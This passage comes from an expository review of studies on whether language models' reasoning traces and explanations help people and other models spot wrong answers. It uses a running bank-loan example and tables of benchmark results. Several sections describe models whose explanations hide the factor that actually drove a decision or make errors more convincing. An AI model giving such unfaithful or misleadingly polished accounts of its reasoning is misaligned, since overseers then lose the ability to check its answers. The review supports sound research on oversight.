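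The models still made mistakes with the trace, answering correctly in 71.5% to 87.5% of cases, and their explanations contained almost exactly the same errors. Without the trace, the explanations were more accurate, at 97.5% or better, because each worked through the tree in full, while the trace recorded only a brief result for each test. The less accurate explanations were more useful to users in one respect, because when a model gave a wrong answer, its explanation contained the wrong step that led to it instead of a correct argument for a different verdict.

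Cahlik and colleagues tested whether the answer and the explanation both came from the trace by randomly reversing some of the decisions recorded in the traces of one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over into both the answer and the explanation, which is good evidence that both came from the trace.

The experiment doesn't show why the model wrote a particular trace. In the bank's case, the model might write "repayments too high" in its trace because of the district. The verdict and the letter would then agree, and reversing that entry would change both, but neither would reveal the district's role.

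Ordinary reasoning models are also much less constrained in how they use a trace than these specially trained ones. A commercial model's reply includes only a few points from pages of trace, and writing the trace first doesn't ensure that the reply includes the point that decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both write a trace before they reply, but in Young's tests R1's replies usually mentioned the cue and GPT-OSS-120B's never did.

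## Do longer reasoning and fuller explanations help readers spot wrong answers?

A credit officer checking the bank's refusals needs to notice the wrong ones, such as that of the second applicant, whose repayments took up only 30% of income. In the existing studies, mistakes by more accurate models usually aren't easier to catch, and reading a long trace helps people only modestly, if at all. No study has yet measured error verifiability in the same model with its reasoning stage on and off.

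### How balanced verifiability works

To measure error verifiability, Zhu and colleagues ask a rater twice whether a model's answer is correct, first showing only the question and answer, then adding the justification. In most of the study, the raters are three small language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They may write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before the first judgment but must make the second immediately.

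Counting the right judgments would not be enough. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer will be right 90% of the time without reading any justifications. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four cells:

| Cell | The model's answer | The rater's first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| FP | wrong | accepted it |
| TN | wrong | rejected it |
| FN | correct | rejected it |
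| TP | correct | accepted it |

Each cell's score, v, is the share of its answers that the rater judges correctly after reading the justification. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four scores:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

If every justification persuades the rater to accept the answer, the rater is right about all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The four scores are then 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, the same as random guessing. The average is higher only if the justifications make the rater more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones.

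If a hurried officer looks at the second applicant's form and accepts the refusal, that case goes in the FP cell. An explanation that led the officer to overturn the refusal would raise the score.

### Accurate models and convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). These are the results for GSM8K, averaged over the three raters.

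| Model | Accuracy | FP | TN | FN | TP | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.779 | 0.595 | 0.764 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.804 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.882 | 0.506 | 0.768 | 0.898 | 0.982 | 0.788 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.754 | 0.469 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.962 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.978 | 0.157 | 0.355 | 0.927 | 0.967 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.959 | 0.073 | 0.263 | 0.950 | 0.991 | 0.569 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.972 | 0.223 | 0.429 | 0.916 | 0.991 | 0.640 |
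| Grok-4 | 0.927 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.627 |

Qwen3-8B's published total doesn't match its four cells, which average 0.602, but it ranks below the first three models either way.

The four most accurate models have the four lowest scores, and almost all of the difference comes from wrong answers. When the rater had initially accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, the justification led the rater to reject it only 7% of the time. When the rater had initially rejected a wrong answer, it accepted the answer 74% of the time after reading DeepSeek-V3's justification, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 8B.

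Zhu and colleagues report this pattern on all five benchmarks, but high accuracy doesn't always come with low verifiability. On MATH500, Llama 4 Maverick has the highest score, 0.833, with an accuracy of 90.3%. Qwen3-8B has the highest score on TruthfulQA, although it is more accurate there than the three other small models.

The size of the gap is also open to doubt. DeepSeek-V3 is right 98.5% of the time on MATH500, so half of its score depends on the roughly three questions in 200 that it gets wrong. Those questions are also likely to be unusually hard or ambiguous, and the small raters may miss an error because the question is too hard for them, regardless of the justification. Sorting the answers by the rater's first judgment only partly solves this problem. A fairer test would compare how different models justify the same wrong answer to the same question.

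Some correct answers may also count as wrong, because on the three multiple-choice benchmarks a program marks a response as incorrect if it can't find the letter of the chosen option. A rater who rightly accepted such a response would appear to have missed an error.

### What happened after preference training

Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B through their training. Both began as plain text-prediction models, which their developers trained first on example answers and then on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other.

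On GSM8K, Tulu's score in the FP cell, which is the share of wrong answers accepted at first sight that the rater then caught, fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after preference training. It rose to 0.656 in the finished model, after one more stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all justifications more fluent and so removes awkwardness that might have revealed a mistake.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Elsewhere in the paper, the finished Tulu model scores 0.506 and 0.424 in the same setting, so the measurement seems to vary by more than the drop. The drop was much smaller on MATH500 (from 0.626 to 0.602), and the score rose slightly on MMLU.

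The paper is also too pessimistic in describing verifiability as stagnant over training. From the first version of each model to the last, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 on each of the four benchmarks tested, and more than half of the rise came from training on example answers. Preference training and the final stage made little further difference to v_bal, although they made the models much more accurate on some benchmarks. For example, Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% to 88.2% over those stages, while its v_bal fell from 0.854 to 0.839.

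### Which of the seven models were reasoning?

The comparison of seven models is not a controlled test of reasoning tokens. Zhu and colleagues used each model's standard chat format and excluded any hidden reasoning from the justifications, but they don't state the thinking settings of the models that answered the questions. Grok-4 is a reasoning model, but Qwen3-8B can run with or without thinking, so its results could come from either mode. The "thinking" condition the paper describes in detail applies to the raters.

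Grok-4 scored lower than Llama 4 Maverick, a standard model, on all five benchmarks. It scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the two mathematics benchmarks and lower on the other three. These models come from different companies and make different mistakes, so the gaps could have many causes. The results show that a model can be very accurate and still write justifications that hide its errors from these raters, but not whether a reasoning stage makes those errors easier or harder to spot.

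### Do justifications help people?

Zhu and colleagues ran a trial with 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged 16 answers to MATH500 problems of medium difficulty, half of them with a justification. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The justifications didn't help much, but the difference is only about four of the roughly 150 judgments in each condition, far too few to conclude that justifications do harm.

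The language models' results suggest that a justification added little for the students because they could check the answers on their own. Without a justification or a chance to work through the problem, the models were right 55.0% of the time, barely better than chance. Giving them a justification raised this to 84.8%, and letting them work through the problem instead raised it to 85.0%. A justification might be more useful to someone who couldn't solve the problem.

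Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in that position. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25, which saw:

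- only the answer,
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace,
- the answer and a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini,
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 argued after the fact that the answer was correct, or
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers and of wrong answers that each group accepted. The last column is the difference in percentage points, and a larger difference means people told the two apart better.

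| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are persuasive but not informative, because an explanation that only persuaded people would make them accept more answers of both kinds. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, because people who read it accepted more wrong answers as well.

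The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But the reported rate is highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%), compared with 41.9% for the trace, 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 40.9% for the two-sided one.

None of these groups did well. Even people who saw the full trace or the two-sided explanation judged only 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so it has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, and the main text reports no significance tests. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

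People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them judge answers. They rated the one-sided explanation as helpful in 83.0% of cases, but the trace in only 56.5%. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, yet they judged more answers correctly in the latter case (66.7% versus 55.8%). Most of the answers that followed an unhelpful trace were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning, which a polished explanation of the same answer could remove.

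The study also doesn't compare reasoning models with standard ones. R1 produced every answer, and a different model wrote the after-the-fact explanations. The results can suggest what a company should display next to a reasoning model's answer, but not whether a reasoning model's own explanation would expose more errors than a standard model's.

### A plain sequence of steps may be easiest to check

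Longer explanations usually come with more structure, such as a plan, headings or a list of subproblems. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) examines whether this structure makes mistakes easier to find. GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning for the same problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They planted a single error, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the texts. Fifty people tried to identify the faulty step.

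| Format | Located the planted error (%) | Saw an error in a correct text (%) | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Subproblems, solved in order | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 73.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| Reusable template, then solution | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |

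The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best and led to the fewest false alarms. The subproblem format was nearly as good for locating errors, but its readers saw errors that weren't there almost three times as often.

People saw each format only once in the error task, so every figure comes from fewer than 50 judgments. They also saw the same problem in all six formats, which could have helped them spot errors by comparing the texts. For one of the three kinds of problem, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, so the test wasn't the same for every format. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences are not.

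Lim and colleagues compared formats, not amounts of reasoning. GPT-5 wrote all the texts for display, and they were short, with about four steps on average. Reading a trace of several thousand tokens that includes abandoned attempts is different, even if both are loosely "step by step". If these results carry over, a reasoning model would help its readers most by reasoning for as long as it needs and then presenting the argument as a short, plain sequence.

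### When another model follows the trace

Testing explanations on people is slow, so some researchers give one model's trace to another model instead. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested five open-weight reasoning models by replacing each model's own trace with one from another model. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from the traces and recorded whether different models reached the same answer. On medical calculations, sharing a trace raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%.

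A trace that leads several models to the same answer must be fairly clear, but a clear argument for a wrong answer will also produce agreement. On average, the models answered no more than about 40% of the medical questions correctly, whichever trace they received. Two models can't both be right more often than that, so at most about 40 percentage points of the 66% agreement can be on correct answers. In the remaining 26 points or more, both models must have given the same wrong answer.

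A poor trace can also make a better model less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own trace but only 24% of the time with traces from NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. GPT-OSS-20B could have solved many of these problems but followed the faulty reasoning it was given, which is a problem for anyone relying on the trace to catch mistakes.

Pal and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning on the medical questions to see how this affects their traces. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 rose slightly, from 11% to 18%. The five models that read its traces agreed with each other more often (39%, up from 11%), but their accuracy didn't improve (30% before and 29% after). For Llama 3.2 3B, the readers' agreement rose from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%. Training can therefore make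 a trace more likely to lead readers to the same answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

People seem to like the traces that models agree on. Fifteen researchers in computer science or health care rated traces from four sources, and the sources whose traces produced more agreement among models generally got higher ratings for clarity. This is only suggestive, because there were just four sources. The raters also didn't have to decide whether the answers were right, so the ratings measure plausibility rather than error verifiability.

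### Following an argument or copying its conclusion

A model given a reasoning trace may not need to follow the argument if the trace contains the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this by cutting the traces of stronger reasoning models into ten parts and revealing them one at a time to weaker models. At each point, they either made the weaker model answer immediately or let it continue the reasoning.

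With the complete trace, the weaker models almost matched the stronger ones. The average gap on AIME problems was less than 0.2 percentage points, although the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only about 16% of these problems on its own. But the weaker models were mostly copying the answer from the trace. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the correct answer.

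When the weaker models could continue the reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the trace had stated the answer, so an unfinished trace can help another model. Copying also mattered less on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before that point, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the material.

Pal and colleagues removed stated answers from their traces, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, because a trace that ends just before the last addition still makes the answer easy to work out. Cheng and colleagues also show that readers can reach the same answer as a trace without checking it. A credit officer who copies "refuse" from the end of a long trace onto the form, for example, would agree with the model every time without checking its reasoning.

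### Do reasoning models' traces transfer better?

In the studies by Pal and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, the readers get traces from reasoning models, except in Pal and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) compared two reasoning models with two standard models prompted to reason step by step. Ten small models then read the reasoning and answered the same questions.

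Their "verifiability" is the percentage of questions on which a reader model reaches the same answer as the model that wrote the reasoning, whether or not that answer is correct. This makes it closer to Pal and colleagues' agreement measure than to Zhu and colleagues' balanced verifiability. Reasoning that always persuaded the reader would score 100% on verifiability but only 0.5 on balanced verifiability.

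"Reusability" measures how easily the reasoning changes a reader's answer, for better or worse. It uses only the questions that the writer answered correctly. If the reader gets such a question wrong on its own, it receives the genuine reasoning. If it gets the question right, it receives a corrupted version that leads to a wrong answer. Reusability is

R = 100 × (H + D) / C,

where C is the number of questions the writer answered correctly, H is the number on which genuine reasoning corrected the reader, and D is the number on which corrupted reasoning misled it. The table gives verifiability first and reusability second.

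| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B (standard) | Llama 3.1 8B (standard) | Phi-4-reasoning 14B | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.5 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 73.5 | 88.4 / 83.5 | 80.3 / 66.6 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 78.6 / 39.1 | 72.0 / 65.4 | 89.1 / 43.7 | 80.3 / 33.8 |
| StrategyQA (several-step facts) | 57.1 / 42.1 | 45.0 / 43.4 | 58.5 / 45.3 | 61.6 / 44.6 |
| ARC (science) | 49.9 / 35.9 | 47.3 / 42.7 | 69.7 / 43.4 | 62.6 / 32.3 |
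| CommonsenseQA | 41.9 / 34.3 | 44.4 / 36.6 | 70.1 / 43.5 | 59.6 / 31.9 |

Both reasoning models' traces are more verifiable than those of both standard models on all five benchmarks, but they are not consistently more reusable. The abstract incorrectly says they are not consistently better on either measure. The size of the verifiability lead varies: DeepSeek-R1 leads Gemma by less than a point on GSM8K and by almost 18 points on CommonsenseQA.

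DeepSeek-R1's low reusability doesn't mean that its reasoning was hard to use. Each writer had to corrupt its own reasoning, but Aggarwal and colleagues report in a later version of the study that DeepSeek-R1 often declined and returned correct reasoning instead, which kept D low. The later version scores help and harm separately. On the ARC science questions, DeepSeek-R1's uncorrupted reasoning corrected 70.4% of the readers' mistakes, the most of the four writers. Phi-4-reasoning's corrected the fewest, 53.8%, but its corrupted reasoning misled readers the most on every benchmark.

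These two reasoning models write reasoning that more reliably leads other models to the same conclusions. That helps readers when the conclusion is right, but makes the error hard to spot when it is wrong.

### Two ways to make errors easier to see

If using a better model doesn't automatically make wrong answers easier to spot, rewriting the justifications might help. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, using Tulu 3.1 8B to rewrite justifications from three small standard models without changing the original answers.

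Changing only the style did not work reliably. Simplified wording, numbered steps and a more professional tone all lowered v_bal on GSM8K for every model. Making justifications sound less certain didn't help much either. The researchers used three measures of a model's confidence to choose which justifications to hedge, but hedging all or none of them usually worked as well as hedging the least confident ones. The models' confidence often didn't match whether they were right, so it wasn't a useful guide to which justifications to hedge.

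Two methods did work. In the first, reflect-and-rephrase, a rewriting model compares the justification with several other responses to the same question, finds where they disagree, and rewrites the justification so that the doubtful steps stand out. If the bank's model refused the second applicant but most of its other attempts found that 30% was within the limit, the rewriting model would flag the letter's claim that repayments were too high.

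In the second, oracle-rephrase, the rewriting model splits the justification into separate claims, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten text shows a note next to each problematic claim. The table gives the change in v_bal.

| Method | Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified wording | GSM8K | −0.080 | −0.059 | −0.058 |
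| Reflect-and-rephrase | GSM8K | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | MATH500 | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | TruthfulQA | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase | MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase | TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

Both methods need information from outside the justification because a false step usually looks like the correct ones. A rewriter that sees only the justification can only restate the error more neatly. In mathematics, other attempts at the same problem provide the missing information, since a slip in one calculation often won't recur in the next. This works less well for facts. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every attempt, and the agreement then makes the error look more credible. That could explain the drops on TruthfulQA and why factual questions needed a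 separate checker.

The gains are modest, considering how much help oracle-rephrase provides. On MMLU, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score in the FP cell from 0.293 to 0.509, so the rater still accepted about half of the wrong answers in that cell, even with the fact-checker's notes in the text. Anyone able to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 check every claim might do better to ask it the original question. Language models, which may have their own biases, did all the rating, so people might not benefit by the same amount.

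Reflect-and-rephrase may be the more promising method for reasoning models. Their traces often contain several attempts at a problem and checks that gave different results, which is the kind of information the method has to collect separately for a standard model. A reply could include those disagreements, for instance by telling the credit officer that one calculation put the repayments within the limit. Zhu and colleagues didn't try this, and Young's finding that replies omit much of what the traces mention suggests it wouldn't happen without a specific instruction or training.

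## On which explanation tasks does reasoning help, and on which does it hurt?

Suppose a borrower with a perfect record suddenly stops paying, and the bank uses its model to work out why. The cause might be a lost job, an illness or a failed bank transfer. The explanation is the answer itself, and it is right or wrong depending on what happened to the borrower. A loan refusal letter, by contrast, explains the model's own decision. A model could be good at working out why a borrower defaulted and still give false reasons for refusing a loan.

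The broadest comparison across tasks covers explanations of observations, like the one about the borrower. It measures whether reasoning helps a model find a better explanation of the facts, but not whether the model explains its own answers more faithfully.

### Finding an explanation for the facts

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on abductive reasoning, which is inferring a plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. It used 50 records from each of 27 existing datasets, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis and detective stories to software failures and materials science. For the 21 datasets that give the model all the evidence at once, each model answered every question three times directly and three times with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The other six datasets reveal the evidence gradually, and the models answered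 those questions only directly, without the step-by-step prompt.

In some tasks, the model must choose an explanation. In an example from one dataset, a man's wife has a public holiday off, and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The model must decide whether they spent the day cycling or had no time to do anything. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on this dataset for seven of the eight models and lowered it by less than a point for the eighth, Gemini-3.8-Flash.

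Other tasks ask the model to propose its own explanation, which is much harder. On the dataset with the couple, the average score was 84.5% for choosing an explanation and 38.2% for proposing one. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded most of the proposed explanations as either matching the reference or not. The table shows percentage scores for five of these tasks, first for direct answers and then for step-by-step reasoning.

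| Model | Logic (NeuLR) | Medical cases (MedCaseReasoning) | Biomedical hypotheses (LLM4BioHypoGen) | Materials science (Matter to Mechanism) | Unusual everyday situations (UNcommonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7 → 64.7 | 62.0 → 66.0 | 70.0 → 64.0 | 76.7 → 64.7 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.7 → 66.0 | 54.4 → 60.7 | 67.1 → 66.0 | 59.3 → 60.7 | 71.3 → 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0 → 70.7 | 49.3 → 54.0 | 62.0 → 62.7 | 69.3 → 53.3 | 66.0 → 58.0 |
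| Qwen-3.5-27B | 52.7 → 66.7 | 42.0 → 37.5 | 71.3 → 68.2 | 57.3 → 57.9 | 74.7 → 63.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.0 → 64.0 | 24.7 → 25.3 | 63.3 → 65.3 | 47.3 → 40.7 | 73.3 → 68.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.0 → 62.0 | 14.7 → 18.7 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 41.3 → 45.3 | 64.0 → 55.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3 → 68.0 | 23.3 → 42.7 | 62.0 → 67.3 | 48.7 → 42.7 | 48.7 → 47.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 3.3 → 37.3 | 8.0 → 20.7 | 36.7 → 52.7 | 23.3 → 12.0 | 34.7 → 18.7 |

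Salimi and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps when a model must derive an explanation by connecting pieces of evidence, and often hurts when it must propose an open-ended hypothesis. The logic and medical results support the first claim. Seven of the eight models improved on each task, and the gains on logic were often very large. On the everyday situations, reasoning made seven models worse and helped none.

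The evidence on scientific hypotheses is less clear. On materials science hypotheses, five models did worse with reasoning and the other three improved slightly. GPT-5.6-Luna was among those that did worse, falling by 12 points. On biomedical hypotheses, which seem just as open-ended, five models improved with reasoning.

One of the paper's main examples of harm is also questionable. With reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40.0% to 2.7% on UniADILR-HGc, a formal logic task in which the answer must match the reference exactly, though Salimi and colleagues describe it as open-ended. Reasoning also made the model much worse on ProofWriter, another exact-match logic task, but it gained 34 points on the logic task graded by a language model. It may therefore have reasoned well but worded its answers differently from the references.

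Step-by-step reasoning raised the average score across all the datasets for four of the eight models, by up to 10 points. The other four changed little, and the largest loss was 1.5 points.

Individual results are imprecise because each dataset had only 50 records. GPT-5.6-Luna's 12-point drop on materials science amounts to about six records. Repeating each question three times shows how much a model's answers vary, but not whether another 50 records would give the same result. The Qwen models also did not finish many of their step-by-step runs, and their scores cover only the finished ones. Qwen-3.5-4B's rise from 23.3% to 42.7% on medical cases could be overstated if it tended to leave the harder cases unfinished. The gains of 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-4-31B are probably more trustworthy.

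Incomplete references are a problem here too, because a model that proposes a plausible reason why a battery loses capacity gets no credit unless the reference includes the same one. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean a worse hypothesis. Salimi and colleagues checked random samples of the judge's decisions but didn't measure its accuracy systematically.

### Are longer traces worse?

Salimi and colleagues also split three models' written reasoning into steps and compared the number of steps with accuracy. On questions of under 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. Gemma-4-31B needed more steps to do well. Its accuracy rose from 18.4% at one step to 78.6% at six, then fell with more steps.

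As in the simulatability tests, hard questions may produce both the longer traces and the lower scores, so the decline doesn't establish that longer reasoning leads the models to abandon the right explanation. The researchers found the same decline among short, medium and long questions, which rules out question length as the only cause. Difficulty could still explain it, since a short question can be very hard.

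The same problem affects the most impressive result in favor of reasoning. On questions of over 2,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 27.5% of the time when it answered directly and 85.8% when it wrote three or four steps. The first figure covers all the long questions, but the second covers only those on which the model wrote three or four steps, and these may have been easier. To isolate the effect of reasoning length, researchers would need to make a model reason at different lengths on the same questions.

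Correct traces used an average of 72% of the facts in the question, while incorrect ones used 61%. Correct traces also compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. Incorrect traces more often included a claim that the model later contradicted without acknowledging it, and this difference appeared from the first steps. A long trace can therefore still omit some of the evidence.

Sometimes the trace and the answer don't agree. In a puzzle about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna's trace described Justin Tanner, the real murderer, as a likely suspect, but its answer named Ed Puckett. In another mystery, Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly named Clara, although its trace ended with a discussion of the other suspect. These examples are weak evidence because both traces read like summaries rather than raw traces, and may omit the step that connected the reasoning to the answer.

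### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Salimi and colleagues mainly varied whether the prompt asked models to reason step by step, which is different from switching on the reasoning a model learned in training. They turned off or minimized this built-in reasoning for the tasks in which evidence arrives gradually, but they don't report doing so for the tasks in the table. Some of the "direct" answers in the table may therefore have followed hidden reasoning, which would make the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is.

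The better evidence on trained reasoning comes from studies that switch the reasoning stage on and off or compare sibling models, and several of these cover particular kinds of task.

### Everyday arguments

Formal logic and ordinary conversation have different standards for what follows from a statement. In standard logic, "A" always implies "A or B", so if you ought to recycle a bottle, it follows that you ought to recycle it or burn it at home. Most people would reject that conclusion, since it suggests that burning the bottle is acceptable. But someone who hears "you may have cake or fruit" will conclude that they may have cake, although this doesn't follow in standard logic.

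Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, had Gemini 3 Flash generate short arguments of this kind from a few examples. Annotators with expertise in logic selected 200 of them, and the researchers asked models whether each conclusion followed. Two of the reasoning models have standard counterparts that their developers trained from the same base model. The researchers told the standard models to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that matched the everyday judgment, with the standard model first and the reasoning model second.

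| Who accepts the argument | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal logic and everyday use | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Neither | 100 → 100 | 95.0 → 100 |
| Only formal logic | 42.5 → 22.5 | 66.7 → 2.5 |
| Only everyday use | 47.9 → 34.6 | 55.4 → 40.0 |

The reasoning models did at least as well as their non-reasoning counterparts when the two standards agreed, but followed formal logic more often when the standards conflicted. In one case, Qwen3-30B-Thinking was asked whether "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". It worked through the logical definition of "if" and answered yes. The reasoning is correct in classical logic, but it would be a baffling explanation for someone asking an ordinary question.

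The reasoning models' low agreement with everyday judgments on the disputed arguments is more a matter of interpretation than of ability. When Ozeki and colleagues gave the models a short instruction to consider what people would naturally infer, OLMo-Think's agreement rose from 30.6% to 74.7%, and Qwen3-Thinking's rose from 27.5% to 75.6%. OLMo-Think then did better than its standard counterpart (64.2%), while Qwen3-Thinking remained slightly behind its own (80.3%). The paper describes this kind of control as limited, which fits the results for the two GPT-OSS models, whose agreement reached only about 50%.

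The reasoning also became easier to classify. Two annotators looked for signs of formal or everyday reasoning in 34 responses from each Qwen model. They agreed moderately about the reasoning model (Cohen's kappa 0.48) but hardly at all about the standard one (0.19). Readers may therefore find it easier to tell which kind of reasoning a reasoning model has used, even when it is the wrong kind for the conversation. This applies only to the models' working, because the researchers had told the reasoning models to reply with a single word.

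The everyday judgments come from the literature on logic and linguistics, not from a survey. People might disagree about some of the 200 arguments, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model misjudged what people would say.

### Moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so the reasons matter more than usual. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Language models then rated the justifications on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through respect for rules and social order (stage 4) to universal ethical principles (stage 6).

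Reasoning models wrote an average of 387 words, compared with 241 for general chat models, but the type of training did not significantly affect the stage overall (p = 0.065). Among the largest models, those trained for reasoning scored somewhat higher (p = 0.039). Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest average, 6.00, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.33, slightly below DeepSeek V3.1 at 5.50.

The scale leaves little room for improvement. All 13 models averaged at least stage 5, and 86% of the responses were at stage 5 or 6, whereas about half of human adults reason at stage 4. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. When almost every response appeals to rights and principles, the rating can't show whether the extra 146 words contain better arguments. A response can also reach a high stage without giving a good reason, since someone can appeal to human dignity to support either side of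 a dilemma.

A more useful test is whether a model's reasons fit the action it chose. Some models justified their choices with lofty principles but chose actions more typical of a lower stage. This gap was smallest for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and Kasat and colleagues suggest that reasoning training narrows it. But another reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, had one of the largest gaps. Size, developer or other training could explain the differences between models just as well.

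### Scientific fact-checking

In fact-checking, a model can reach the correct verdict but explain it poorly. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study that it cites. Experts had already explained what was wrong with every claim. The researchers asked three models for a verdict and an explanation, then divided each explanation into separate criticisms, such as that the claim generalizes too hastily from a small study or that it leaves out an important result.

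The table gives results in percent. For the last two columns, the models had the full study and detailed instructions.

| Model | False claims rejected without seeing the study | False claims rejected with the study | Claims with reasoning that matched the expert's | Lines of criticism judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 73.4 | 15.5 | 80.3 |
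| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 44.6 | 8.3 | 86.9 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B rejected almost the same share of claims, but GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's about twice as often. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected far fewer claims, but its criticisms of the ones it rejected were usually sound. Ranking the models by their verdicts would therefore be a poor way to judge which explains best.

All three models rejected more claims when they couldn't see the study. Every claim was false, so a model that tends to reject health claims would do well without reading anything. The models might also have memorized the experts' reviews, which are public. In either case, an explanation that discusses the study could justify a verdict the model would have reached without it.

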